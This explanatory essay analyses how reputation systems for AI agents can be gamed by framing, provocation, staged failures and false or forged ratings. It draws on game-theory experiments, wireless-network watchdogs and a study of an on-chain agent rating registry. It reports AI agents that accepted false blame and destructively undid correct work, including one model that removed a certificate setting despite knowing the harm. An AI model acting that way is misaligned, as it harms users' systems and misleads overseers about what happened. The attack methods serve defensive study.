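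Economists later tested the model on 200 subjects at a university in Mexico City, and the results partly contradicted it. According to the theory, a provocateur makes both players more hawkish, while a peacemaker has no effect because everyone knows it would call for peace in any case. In the experiment, subjects chose the hawkish action 36.4 per cent of the time with no third party, 33.8 per cent with a provocateur and 18.5 per cent with a peacemaker. Only the peacemaker's effect was statistically significant.

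According to the theory, the provocateurs should have sent the hawkish message only when the cost they had observed was in the middle range, which was about 11 per cent of the time. They sent it 49.5 per cent of the time, with no clear relation to the cost. Even so, subjects became more hawkish after hawkish messages and less hawkish after dovish ones. The experimenters suggest that a public message draws both players' attention to the same action, even if it contains no information. If so, M can start a fight without inside knowledge of A. The provocateurs had no effect on average, probably because they called for peace about as often as for conflict. The experiment doesn't show whether players would keep listening to a provocateur that always called for conflict.

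### Retaliatory feedback on eBay

Retaliation has also been a problem in online marketplaces. Until 2008, buyers and sellers on eBay could publicly leave negative ratings for each other. Suppose M sells A a broken camera and A truthfully leaves a negative rating. M can then leave one for A in return. A third party sees two traders accusing each other, and A has a bad mark for telling the truth. A could have avoided it by not complaining, but then M would have had no bad mark for the sale.

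Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels studied this pattern in *Engineering Trust* (2013) and found that the two sides' ratings depended heavily on each other, with sellers' complaints tending to come soon after buyers' complaints. They tested two remedies in laboratory markets. The first kept both ratings hidden until both sides had rated or the time had run out, so that nobody could rate in response to a rating. The second added a rating that only buyers could give. Both remedies made the ratings more informative and the markets more efficient.

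eBay chose a version of the one-sided remedy. In 2007 it added anonymous, detailed ratings of sellers, and in 2008 it stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers at all. This protects an honest buyer from a vindictive seller, but an honest seller can no longer warn others about a dishonest buyer, and a buyer can threaten a bad rating to get a refund it doesn't deserve. Hidden ratings don't have this drawback. They wouldn't stop M from filing a false complaint in the expectation that A will complain, but M would have to act before knowing whether A had.

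### When a provoked agent has kept the norm

Suppose J knows the whole story. Whether A kept the norm still depends on what A did in return, and to whom.

Most norms that allow retaliation would permit answering one defection with one defection. The six-round table suggests using final scores as a rough measure of proportion, since both players end with 17 points. If A had played grim trigger while M went back to cooperating, A would have ended with 21 points and M with 11. When an agent ends well ahead because another agent wronged it, its retaliation was out of proportion. In that case, J should judge each of A's defections separately. The one in round 4 is justified, but those in rounds 5 and 6 are breaches that M provoked.

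An agent that retaliates against the wrong party still commits a breach, as when M cheats A and A then cheats B. The case is different if M disguised itself as B, because A aimed a permitted response at the agent that seemed to have wronged it.

American courts deal with a related problem in entrapment cases. Federal courts use a subjective test from the Supreme Court's decisions in *Sorrells* (1932) and *Sherman* (1958). Once there is evidence that officers induced the crime, the prosecution must show that the defendant was already disposed to commit it. In *Jacobson* (1992), officials had sent the defendant mailings for 26 months before he ordered anything illegal. The Court reversed his conviction because the prosecution hadn't shown that his disposition was independent of the mailings. California and several other states use an objective test, under which a court asks whether the officers'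 methods would have led a normally law-abiding person to offend.

Under the subjective test, the verdict depends on how J describes A's disposition. A tit-for-tat player is disposed to defect against a partner who has just defected but not against one who cooperates, and how it treats cooperators matters more to a future partner. J could estimate A's disposition to defect against cooperators by looking at its defections against partners that had not defected in the previous round. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) defines similar measures, counting it as retaliation when a player defects right after its opponent does, and as forgiveness when the player cooperates instead. An agent that always defects would also retaliate every time, so J has to compare what A does after a partner defects with what it does after a partner cooperates.

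Critics of the subjective test complain that it puts the defendant's past on trial. The objection is stronger when M may have provoked the defendant's past conduct. If J recorded those provoked responses as plain defections, they now look like evidence of a disposition to defect.

The objective test avoids this because it is about M's conduct. It may also be easier to apply to software than to people, since J can put other agents through the same provocation and count how many retaliate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) does something similar by having models play against 13 scripted strategies, so every model faces the same kind of opponent. But critics of the objective test point out that it can acquit a defendant who needed no persuading, and can convict an unusually vulnerable one if the officers' methods would not have moved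 an ordinary person. J would also have to decide which AI models count as ordinary, and they differ a great deal.

Neither test applies completely here. The American defence applies to inducement by the government, so a defendant lured into a crime by a private rival generally can't use it. Entrapment also presupposes that the defendant committed the offence, but if A responded proportionately, it committed none and needs no excuse. The tests are more useful when A overreacted or retaliated against the wrong party, because they can help J decide whether to record M's pressure alongside A's defection.

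### How language models respond to a defection

Some early models were easy to provoke. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-4 defected permanently after a single defection by the other player, even if that player later cooperated. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 rarely defected first, but played much like grim trigger against opponents that defected more often than they cooperated.

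More recent results are mixed. In tournaments with small models, Payne and Alloui-Cros found that Google's Gemini models retaliated against defectors, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was the most willing to restore cooperation after a partner had exploited it. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a test that closely resembles a provocation. Each agent chose a number, with lower numbers being more cooperative. In round 6, the experimenters raised one opponent's number to 5.625, and the agent facing it retaliated with 5. When they then lowered the opponent's number to 2.5 as a kind of apology, the agent immediately returned to 3.75. A retaliation this brief and mild would be easy to defend to a judge that saw both rounds.

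Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested larger models. They told two copies of the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended, let each decide whether to apologise, showed each the other's message and asked both for their next move. The table covers the cases where one copy defected against a cooperator and then apologised.

| Model | Offender cooperates next | Victim cooperates next |
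|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

Even after an apology, between about a quarter and four fifths of victims defected, depending on the model. Claude also had many cases without an apology, and in those only 46 per cent of victims cooperated. The models chose whether to apologise, so this difference doesn't prove that the apology made victims more forgiving. But an M that wants A to retaliate has no reason to apologise.

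In the same experiment, models sometimes apologised when they were the victims, a weakness unrelated to retaliation. When the models knew only the latest outcome, Mistral apologised in all 30 trials in which it had cooperated and the other copy had defected, and Claude did so in 6 of 30. A judge that reads the messages could easily mistake the victim's apology for a confession. Mistral's apologies would also have looked insincere, because both copies defected in the next round in all 30 trials.

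A's next partner may see that A retaliated without considering what provoked it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play social dilemmas with changing partners, and showed each model what its current partner had done in up to three earlier rounds. Models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. In one version, models could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved, which they would need to know to excuse a justified defection. Models cooperated less in that version, and payoffs reached 23 per cent of the way from universal defection to full cooperation, compared with 32 per cent without the extra information. The experimenters had told every model to maximise its own points, and the models defected often even against partners with good records, so the results don't isolate the penalty for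 a provoked defection. But they give little reason to expect that a fuller history would protect A.

### Restraint and its price

A could protect its record somewhat by retaliating less often. Game theorists have developed forgiving versions of tit-for-tat, mainly to deal with accidents. A generous player lets some defections pass at random, 10 per cent in the version Payne and Alloui-Cros use. This eventually ends a feud that began by mistake, but M's provocation would still succeed nine times out of ten.

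Forgiving more often would make A harder to provoke, but it would also invite exploitation, which is the main objection to restraint. With the payoffs used above, M gains 2 points by defecting once against a cooperating A, and loses 3 in the next round if A retaliates. If A forgives with probability *g*, M's expected gain is 2 − 3(1 − *g*) = 3*g* − 1. When *g* exceeds one third, M gains on average by provoking A, whether or not it cares about A's record. At exactly one third, M breaks even on average, and the chance that A forgives three provocations in a row is only 1 in 27. A therefore can't forgive often enough to withstand a patient attacker without also becoming a target for ordinary cheats.

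Payne and Alloui-Cros found some evidence for the objection. OpenAI's models cooperated much more than Gemini in their tournaments, and did very badly in hostile surroundings. In one tournament Gemini eliminated nearly all its rivals, including OpenAI's agent. But Claude cooperated even more than OpenAI's model and outperformed it when the two met, so cooperating often doesn't by itself make an agent easy to exploit.

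A contrite player that defects by accident accepts its partner's retaliation and goes on cooperating, which stops the alternating feud after one exchange. This requires both players to keep track of who is in good standing. Contrition won't stop A from answering M's deliberate defection, because A has done nothing to be contrite about. But it does produce a record that is easier to judge, in which every defection by A follows an unanswered defection by M. If the two disagree about who defected first, each may wait for the other to be contrite.

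Waiting before retaliating gives A time to find out who harmed it and whether it was an accident, but the delay makes A look worse if J has a short memory. Suppose A had waited until round 6 to retaliate for M's defection in round 3. A judge that sees only the last three rounds would then see A's defection without its cause after rounds 6, 7 and 8, instead of only after round 6. A could also wait for two defections in a row before retaliating, but M could then defect every other round without being punished. A's record would stay clean, but A would average only 1.5 points a round while M averaged 4.

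A better reply to the objection is that somebody other than A can punish M. A reports the defection to J and either keeps cooperating or stops dealing with M. Since M gains 2 from defecting when A doesn't retaliate, a bad mark from J deters the defection if it lowers M's later payoffs by more than 2. If J upholds only half of all honest complaints, the mark has to lower them by more than 4. Reporting also depends on J deciding quickly and on A being able to complain safely, which eBay's buyers could not do while sellers could rate them in return.

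A contract could compensate A without any retaliation. Tewolde and colleagues let models propose and vote on contracts under which players pay each other depending on their actions. Payoffs reached 80 per cent of the way from universal defection to full cooperation, compared with 59 per cent when the same partners played repeatedly instead. If M has to pay A whenever M defects, A loses nothing by not retaliating, and M has no retaliation to show to J. In these experiments, the program running the game had access to every move and could enforce the payments. Outside them, somebody has to establish that M defected before A is paid, and M can dispute that too.

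## Staging a scene in which innocent conduct looks like defection

Restraint protects A only if M needs A to react. M can instead arrange events so that A seems to break the norm while following it. Suppose B, who is in good standing, asks A for help, and M delays the message until after the deadline. B truthfully reports that it asked and got no answer. J marks A bad, although every entry in the record is true and A never had a chance to help.

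When M stages the scene, A has nothing to justify and may not even know that anything happened, so a more forgiving strategy wouldn't have helped. A provoked agent, by contrast, did what the record shows, and the dispute is about whether its response was justified.

### A neighbour that listens

Engineers met this problem in wireless networks that have no base stations, where devices pass each other's data along in small packets. Some devices, or nodes, agree to forward packets and then drop them. Marti, Giuli and colleagues (2000), in *Mitigating routing misbehavior in mobile ad hoc networks*, proposed a "watchdog" to catch them. Suppose B hands A a packet for C. B can't reach C, but it is close enough to A to overhear what A transmits. B's watchdog keeps a copy of the packet and deletes it when it hears A forward the packet. If it doesn't hear this before a timeout, it adds one to a tally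 of A's failures. Once the tally passes a threshold, B reports A to the packet's original sender.

The watchdog infers a refusal from silence, which can have innocent causes. Another node's transmission may reach B just as A forwards the packet, so B hears only a collision. Or A may have moved out of B's range before forwarding. Marti and colleagues simulated 50 nodes for 200 seconds. Even with no misbehaving nodes, the watchdogs averaged 111 false reports per run when the nodes were always moving, and 39 when they paused for a minute between moves.

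These errors barely reduced the share of packets that arrived, partly because a node that is often out of range or near many collisions is a poor relay anyway. The network can therefore tolerate false reports, but each one penalizes a node that did its job. A companion program for choosing routes rated reported nodes at −100 and other nodes between 0 and 0.8. Marti and colleagues suggest letting a bad rating recover over time, but their simulations were too short to include this.

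M can cause such accidents on purpose. Marti and colleagues describe one method, in which a node transmits strongly enough for the watchdog behind it to hear but too weakly for the next node to receive the packet. They treat this as a way for a guilty node to escape notice, but Khalil and Bagchi (2011) showed in *Stealthy Attacks in Wireless Ad Hoc Networks* that it also shifts the blame onto the next node.

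In the networks that Khalil and Bagchi study, several neighbours, called guards, watch each node. Suppose a malicious node M is supposed to pass a packet to node A, but weakens its signal so that most of the guards hear it and A does not. The guards that hear M count it as having forwarded the packet. Those that also watch A wait for A to forward the packet, and eventually count A as having dropped it, though A never received it.

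M can get the same result while transmitting at full power if a partner transmits to A at the same time, so that the two signals collide at A. Guards outside the partner's range hear only M and blame A. In a third version, which borders on forgery, the partner stands near the previous sender, out of A's hearing, and transmits the packet under M's identity. When a guard's count against A rises too fast, the guard stops communicating with A and alerts A's neighbours, who also cut A off after enough alerts.

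### Duties that A cannot both meet

In Khalil and Bagchi's remaining attack, M sends A a packet that should have gone to another node. The protocol requires nodes to drop packets when they aren't on the route, so A drops it. But A's guards know only that A received a packet, and they expect A to forward it, so A can't satisfy them without breaking the protocol.

The protocol's designers considered letting A announce that it had no route for the packet. They decided against it, partly because malicious nodes could use the same announcement as an excuse for dropping packets, and accepted some false accusations instead. Any judge that considers excuses faces this choice, because a cheat can give the same excuse as an honest agent.

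M can create a similar conflict in the donation game. Suppose A has enough resources for only one more donation, and two identities belonging to M, both in good standing, ask for help at the same time. A helps one and refuses the other. Refusing a good recipient is bad under every assessment rule described so far, so if J records the refusal after the donation, A loses its good mark even though it has just donated to M.

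A kept the norm if it requires only what a donor is able to give. Otherwise A broke it, as any donor in its place would have. Excusing donors who have nothing left makes the norm fairer, but J then has to check whether A had really run out, and it often can't. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel) gives the example of a storage node that falsely claims its disk is full.

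AI agents can also get conflicting instructions from different parties. If A's owner has told it to keep a client's file private, and a marketplace requires A to show its work on request, M only has to request the file. J can then record a breach whichever instruction A follows.

### The last agent to touch the work

M can also do damage itself and leave A as the only visible suspect. This is easy when agents work in sequence, because a mistake may go unnoticed until long after someone makes it. Suppose M tells A that an item costs 10 when it costs 100. A then writes an invoice for three items, with A's name on it and a total of 30 instead of 300.

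Researchers who debug teams of language-model agents call the search for the responsible agent "failure attribution". They mostly study accidents, but anyone judging sabotage would face the same difficulty. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the step at which a failure becomes visible from the decisive error that caused it. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) uses a counterfactual test, under which an agent's error is decisive if correcting that one action would make the task succeed. In the example, correcting either M's price or A's total would produce the right invoice, so both errors are decisive. The definition places the root cause at the earliest decisive error, which is M's.

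M can escape this test by keeping its own step out of the log. If it secretly changes the price in a file that A reads, A's total becomes the earliest decisive error on record. M can also choose a victim whose job is to check other agents' work. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) attributes a failure to the checker if the checker was explicitly responsible for catching the mistake and missed it. This rule is useful for finding the weak point in a system, but if J used it to assign reputations, M could plant an error that A was unlikely to notice, and A would be blamed.

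An AI judge may make cruder mistakes. According to *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), language models identify the responsible agent with low accuracy and often confuse symptoms with causes. The judge's instructions in *VerifyMAS* (2026) address this by forbidding it to name agents merely because they appear near the error, and by requiring an empty list if it can't confidently identify anyone.

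### Confessions to errors that never happened

J could ask A whether it caused the damage, but AI agents sometimes accept blame for things they didn't do. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 365 tasks in areas such as software, banking and social media. In each task, the agent either inherited correct work or produced and checked it itself. A message, file or note then suggested that this work had caused a later problem. The workspace contained good reasons for leaving the work as it was, but the fact that would have refuted the accusation was in a system the agent couldn't reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

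After the agent acted, a program replayed ordinary events to find what it had broken. In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed a website's certificate setting for a mismatch. All 60 test connections succeeded with the setting in place and failed without it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that it had no replacement certificate and that removing the setting would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway.

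The researchers ran 14 models in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Accepted blame at least partly | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

Another AI model judged whether each agent had accepted blame, and it agreed with human experts in 85 per cent of the 60 runs they checked. In 11.5 per cent of its runs, Claude Opus 5 disputed the accusation by citing the evidence in its favour, but damaged the work anyway. When the accusation was part of the project's standing notes, agents were especially likely to accept the blame and make the destructive change, doing both in 39.7 per cent of runs.

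This study tests how agents respond to accusations. It doesn't test attacks on reputation, because no judge read the confessions and no rival gained from them. Mao and colleagues assume an attacker who wants to damage the work itself, but M could use the same accusation to get a confession from A and then show the confession to J.

A confession seems convincing because it harms whoever makes it, so a careless judge assumes that innocent agents rarely confess. Suppose J gives A a 10 per cent chance of being guilty and assumes that guilty agents always confess. If only one innocent agent in a hundred confesses, a confession raises that chance to 92 per cent. With the rates in the table, it should rise to only 76 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 21 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14 per cent for Qwen 3.5 9B. The study included no deserved accusations, so it doesn't show how often guilty models confess.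 If they sometimes deny their guilt, a confession is even weaker evidence. But innocent agents might confess less often when they can check the facts themselves.

J should also check whether the confession contains anything that wasn't in the accusation, because an agent that merely repeats what M told it adds no evidence. An attempted repair can mislead J further. Once A has removed the certificate setting, the website really is down, and J finds a complaint, a confession and an outage. J can tell that the outage came after the accusation only by checking when each happened.

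Mao and colleagues tested several remedies on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3, using four different agent programs. Without any remedy, the two models accepted false blame in 39 per cent of runs and damaged the work in 42 per cent. A written rule that required new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work reduced these rates to 17 and 13 per cent. A safeguard that blocked destructive commands when the recent transcript looked like a false confession, or showed the agent overlooking evidence, reduced them to 19 and 11 per cent. The safeguard prevented damage slightly more often, but the written rule prevented slightly more false confessions, which matter more to A's reputation.

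### Whether A could have complied

Witnesses who saw the event from elsewhere can expose a staged scene. In Khalil and Bagchi's defence, all of M's neighbours count the packets they hear M send, and M has to announce its own total on request. If M has weakened its signal, nearby neighbours have counted more packets than distant ones, and no single total can match both groups' counts. Ordinary interference also causes small differences, so the neighbours react only to large ones.

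The defence against misrouted packets is to tell the guards each packet's route in advance, so A's guards know that A had no duty to forward the packet. In simulations, the full defence made framing 18 times less likely, but it also caused slightly more honest nodes to be cut off because of accidental collisions. It relies on each node having enough honest neighbours, since extra witnesses don't help if M controls what they all see.

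J can apply the same idea to the delayed message by comparing B's log with A's. If B sent a request that A never received, J shouldn't record a refusal. But A could have deleted the request from its log, so a missing entry doesn't prove that A is innocent. *BLADE* (2026) similarly recommends examining what information each agent in a team of AI agents received and how the agent used it. This would clear A of the wrong invoice if the false price was in the file A had been told to use.

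J can reduce the harm from such doubts by treating silence as weaker evidence than a wrongful act. Haeberlen and colleagues treat a missing answer only as grounds for suspicion, which a later answer can remove. *Why Ethereum Needs a Dynamically Available Protocol* goes further, arguing for a design in which validators (the computers that vote on a blockchain's next entries) don't count as faulty when they are offline, because real outages have reduced participation to around 33 per cent.

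Marti and colleagues recommend convicting a node only after repeated silence, which works well against accidents. If each reply has an independent 1 in 20 chance of going missing, three in a row will be lost only once in 8,000 times, so J would rarely convict A by mistake. But if M is blocking A's messages, the losses aren't independent, and M can block three as easily as one. J therefore needs to reach A by another route before treating a long silence as a refusal.

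Treating silence leniently also helps real defectors. Marti and colleagues point out that a node can avoid detection by dropping packets at a rate just below the watchdog's threshold, although it then has to forward the rest. J could respond to an unexplained silence by giving A less urgent work for a while, without marking it as a defector. A would keep its reputation, but M could still win the urgent jobs that A lost.

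## False reports and forged records

M can lie to J, which takes less effort than staging a scene. Suppose A translates a document well for M, and M rates the work 0 out of 100. This is a false opinion, the most familiar kind of slandering, which some researchers call bad-mouthing. M can also invent an interaction, for instance by claiming that A took M's money and delivered nothing when A has never worked for M. Or M can forge a record of what A said or did, such as by writing a rude refusal and passing it off as A's message.

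Digital signatures stop most forgeries. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute from a message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If J ignores unsigned messages, M can't pass off its own words as A's, and any change to A's message makes the signature invalid. This protection lasts only while A keeps its key secret.

M's signature on a review proves that M wrote it, but not that it is true. J could reject claims about jobs that never happened by requiring a receipt signed by A. But a dishonest agent could then avoid bad reviews by never issuing receipts, so a payment record that neither side controls is better evidence. False opinions are the hardest to refute, because a client who gives a good translation 40 out of 100 may be lying or may just be strict.

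### How far one report moves an average

The harm from a false rating depends on how J combines it with the others. Suppose A has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, so they add up to *nm*. If M adds a rating *x*, the new mean is (*nm* + *x*)/(*n* + 1). To bring the mean to a target *t*, M needs

*x* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

Xiong and colleagues applied this formula to the ERC-8004 registry, which accepts any rating between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸ and summarizes ratings with a plain mean. The most-rated agent in their data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. To bring that mean to zero, M needs to post a rating of 1,553 × 0 − 1,552 × 99.9, or about −155,000. The agent would then need nearly 14,000 new ratings of 100 to get back to 90. Its owner could also repair the score at once by posting a huge positive rating from a new account, but then the score would depend only on who had manipulated it last.

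A longer record gives A no real protection, because the rating M needs grows only in proportion to *n*. A would need at least 10³⁶ ratings before M's rating exceeded the registry's limit.

J can prevent this attack by clamping the ratings, which means counting anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 100 as 100. M then has to send several zeros. After *k* of them the mean is *nm*/(*n* + *k*), which reaches the target when

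*k* = *n*(*m* − *t*)/*t*

Pushing the most-rated agent's average below 90 would take 171 ratings of zero. Clamping helps less when an agent has few ratings, and rated agents averaged only 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain. For an agent with four perfect ratings, a single zero lowers the average from 100 to 80.

Even with clamping, it is also easier to ruin a good score with false ratings than to earn one. To raise its mean from 80 to 90, an agent needs one false rating of 100 for each rating it already has. Lowering a mean of 100 to 90 takes only one false zero for every nine existing ratings.

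J could instead use the median, the middle rating when all are in order. M then has to send about as many false ratings as there are honest ones. The table shows how many false ratings M needs to push a score below 90.

| How J combines the ratings | Agent with 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9 | Agent with 4 ratings of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, no limits | 1 | 1 |
| Mean, clamped to 0–100 | 171 | 1 |
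| Median, clamped to 0–100 | more than 1,500 | 4 |

The median protects A by ignoring the minority of ratings that differ from the rest, but this also protects defectors. An agent that cheats four clients in ten keeps a perfect median even if every victim complains. A compromise is the trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest ratings before averaging. If J drops a tenth at each end, an agent can cheat up to a tenth of its clients without affecting its score.

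J could also limit how much each reviewer's ratings count. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. A limit would have stopped that, but M can get around it by opening more accounts.

### What the registry's records show

The reports that Xiong and colleagues collected begin on 29 January 2026 for Ethereum and 3 February for the other two chains, and end on 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
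|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reports without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of a manipulation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no reports after removal of flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged reports on an agent's score | +11.0 | −9.1 | −0.2 |

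A report counted as having evidence if its linked file mentioned a payment or a specific task. The median cost is the fee for one report, because a single rating of 100 was enough to raise the median agent's score to 90. A report that lowers a score costs the same. At Base's median fee, the 171 ratings of zero in the earlier example would cost 46 cents, and submitting enough ratings to control the most-rated agent's median score would cost about four dollars.

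To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced the source of each account's first funds and grouped accounts that shared a source. This heuristic could flag strangers who happened to draw their first funds from the same exchange. Honest reviewers would then be wrongly judged to be coordinating, and their reviews would be ignored.

The last row covers only agents with both flagged and unflagged reports. It gives the displayed score minus the score without the flagged reports, so a plus sign means the flagged reports had raised the score. The study's formula is clear on this, although its description of inflation and deflation "after removal" could suggest the opposite. Flagged reviewers had typically raised scores on Ethereum and lowered them on BNB Smart Chain.

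The lower scores on BNB Smart Chain may not come from framing. One group of 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 reports there about 312 agents, and 73 per cent of those reports gave a score of 70. A script that gives nearly every agent 70 will lower the score of any agent whose other clients gave it 90, even if the script's author meant no harm. The single-report attack would require ratings below zero, but Xiong and colleagues found at most 20 of these on Base and none on BNB Smart Chain.

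The study therefore shows that suppressing a score is cheap, but not that it is common. It also did not measure whether agents lost business because of manipulated scores. Agents had little business to lose, since the median agent on Base with traceable payments had received 70 cents in total. Although that is 259 times the cost of a false report, it is too little to give a rival much reason to file one.

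If the stakes rise, attackers can use existing tools. On Base, a single operator funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts never acted again. The same script could frame ten agents if its author changed the score from 100 to 0.

Honest reviewers can also lower an agent's score by mistake, because the registry sets no common scale. Some reviews on Ethereum used a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100, under the same label. If A has four ratings of 100 and a satisfied client gives it a 5, meaning 5 out of 5, A's mean falls to 81. M could submit a 5 on purpose and later claim that it meant five stars.

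A can post a reply to a false report, but replies don't change the mean. Only the reviewer can withdraw a report, so M could demand money to withdraw it. J can exclude M, because the summary function requires J to list the reviewers it wants to count, and the specification warns against counting everyone. But J then has to know which reviewers to trust, and it consulted the registry because it was dealing with strangers.

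### Requiring proof of an interaction

J could ignore reports from anyone who hasn't dealt with A. The registry lets reviewers attach proof of payment, but nobody checks it. On Base, Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6 per cent of the reports with a claimed proof of payment, the same share as among reports without any evidence. They recommend checking that the payment reached the rated agent's registered wallet before the review.

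Current payment systems make this check difficult. On Base, 669 reports included a payment number, and 668 of those payments went to one escrow account, which holds clients' money until the agent has done the work. That account serves every job on its platform, so the payment alone doesn't show which agent the reviewer hired.

Even with a perfect check, M could hire A once and lie about the result, but the attack would be more expensive. If A charges $1 a job and J accepts one report per job, the 171 zeros would cost M $171. A would receive that money but would have to do 171 jobs for a client trying to ruin it.

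*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) builds a limit on such damage into the payment system. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to others. A payment needs a chain of these trust links from buyer to seller, each with enough free capacity, and it reserves capacity on every link it uses. A good or neutral review releases that capacity, and a bad one permanently removes it.

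M could try to destroy the trust between honest agents by buying their services and making false complaints. To do this, M needs a link into the honest part of the network, and the capacity of that link grows only when M pays an honest agent and reviews it well. Each false complaint uses up as much of this capacity as it destroys on every other link in the chain. If chains have at most *H* links, the total damage to links between honest agents is at most *H* − 1 times what M has paid those agents. With a limit of four links, if M has paid honest agents $100, it can destroy at most $300 of the trust between them.

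When Zhang and colleagues simulated attacks on their system, some reached the limit but none exceeded it. A is still worse off after M's lie, so the system limits framing without preventing it. Approving an ordinary payment also costs between 4 and 21 cents, which is expensive in a market where the median paid agent has earned 70 cents.

### Trusting some reporters more than others

J could give more weight to reporters with good reputations, but those reputations depend on the reports J is weighing. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, solves this problem by calculating all the reputations together.

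In a simplified version, each participant divides one unit of trust among the others. If *cᵢⱼ* is the share that *i* gives to *j*, then *j*'s reputation is

*tⱼ* = Σ*ᵢ* *tᵢcᵢⱼ*

Trust from a reputable participant therefore counts for more. Hoffman and colleagues note that the reputations form the left eigenvector of the matrix of trust values. A computer can approximate this vector by giving everyone equal weight, then repeatedly passing on each participant's weight in the shares that participant has chosen.

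A coalition can defeat this calculation by never passing weight back. Suppose M controls a group of identities that trust only each other, and has treated outsiders well enough that honest participants give the group a share *e* of their trust. In every round, the honest participants lose a fraction *e* of their remaining weight to the group, so the group eventually has all of it, however small *e* is.

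The usual repair is to take a fixed share *a* of everyone's weight in each round and return it to a few participants that the designers trust from the start. If all of these are honest, the honest participants' total weight *H* settles where

*H* = *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*)*H*, so *H* = *a*/(*a* + *e* − *ae*)

If *a* is 10 per cent and *e* is 5 per cent, honest participants keep 69 per cent of the weight, and the coalition holds 31 per cent despite receiving only 5 per cent of their trust. If J uses these weights to average ratings of A, and the honest participants give A 100 while the coalition gives it 0, A scores 69. Raising *a* to 50 per cent cuts the coalition's weight to about 5 per cent. But half of all the weight then goes directly to the participants that the designers chose, so the result depends heavily on whether those participants are honest.

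Weighting can also protect M after a successful attack. Once J has wrongly marked A as bad, A's truthful complaint about M counts for less. Complaints from newcomers also count for less, so M can safely cheat them.

Deposits are another way to make lying expensive. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a reviewer could put down a stake and lose it if the rated agent successfully disputes the report. The stake would be larger where the score protects more money. If M expects to gain *G* from a lie and disputes succeed with probability *q*, the stake deters M only if it is larger than *G*/*q*. Somebody still has to settle the dispute, and penalizing failed accusations can also discourage truthful victims from reporting.

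*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies stakes that the rated agent puts down and loses if it misbehaves. In its model, a larger stake makes cheating less tempting but honest work more expensive. The analysis concerns real misconduct. If M could fool J into a false conviction, A would lose its deposit as well as its good name. A rule that paid the deposit to the accuser would even reward M for lying.

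### When two records conflict

Robie and Yoon, in *CLARINET*, describe a dispute over what was sent that signatures can't settle. Suppose A sends M a signed order for 3 items. M discards it, logs an order for 30 with a meaningless string in place of the signature, and claims that this is what A sent. Now suppose M is the sender. It sends A an order for 30 with a meaningless string in place of the signature, and logs a properly signed order for 3 that it never sent. In both cases, the sender's log has a signed order for 3 and the receiver's has an order for 30 without a valid signature, so an auditor can't tell from the logs which of them lied.

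J sees the same two logs in both cases. The sender has a valid order for 3, and the receiver has an invalid order for 30. If J always believes receivers, M can invent orders from A, and if J always believes senders, M can make A look like a liar. Ignoring badly signed orders doesn't fully protect A either. A signature doesn't prove delivery, so M can show J the valid order for 3 and complain that A never filled it.

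CLARINET adds a witness, which receives each message from the sender, signs it and passes it to the receiver. Any of the three can later ask another for a signed fingerprint of the message in its log. Each keeps its own scores for the other two, giving a strong penalty when it knows who cheated and a weak penalty to both suspects when it doesn't know which one did.

Suppose M is the witness and corrupts A's signature on a message to B. B can't tell whether A or M corrupted it, so B gives both a weak penalty. B then sends A a fingerprint of what it received, along with M's signature. A can see that M signed something A never sent, and gives M a strong penalty.

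A has still lost some of its reputation with B. In the simulations, a score is a fraction that starts at 1/1. A reward adds 1 to the top and bottom, a weak penalty adds 1 to the bottom, and a strong penalty adds 3 to the bottom. If none of them has dealt with the others before, M's score with A falls to 1/4 and A's score with B falls to 1/2. B won't use anyone with a score of 1/2 or less as a witness, so one weak penalty disqualifies a newcomer until it earns a reward. The same penalty would lower the score of an agent with a hundred rewards only to 101/102.

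Robie and Yoon prove that an honest participant never gets a harsher penalty than the malicious one over the same message. This is a weaker guarantee than never penalising an honest participant. M might accept the harsher penalty on an identity it can discard, but A must first agree to use that identity as a witness.

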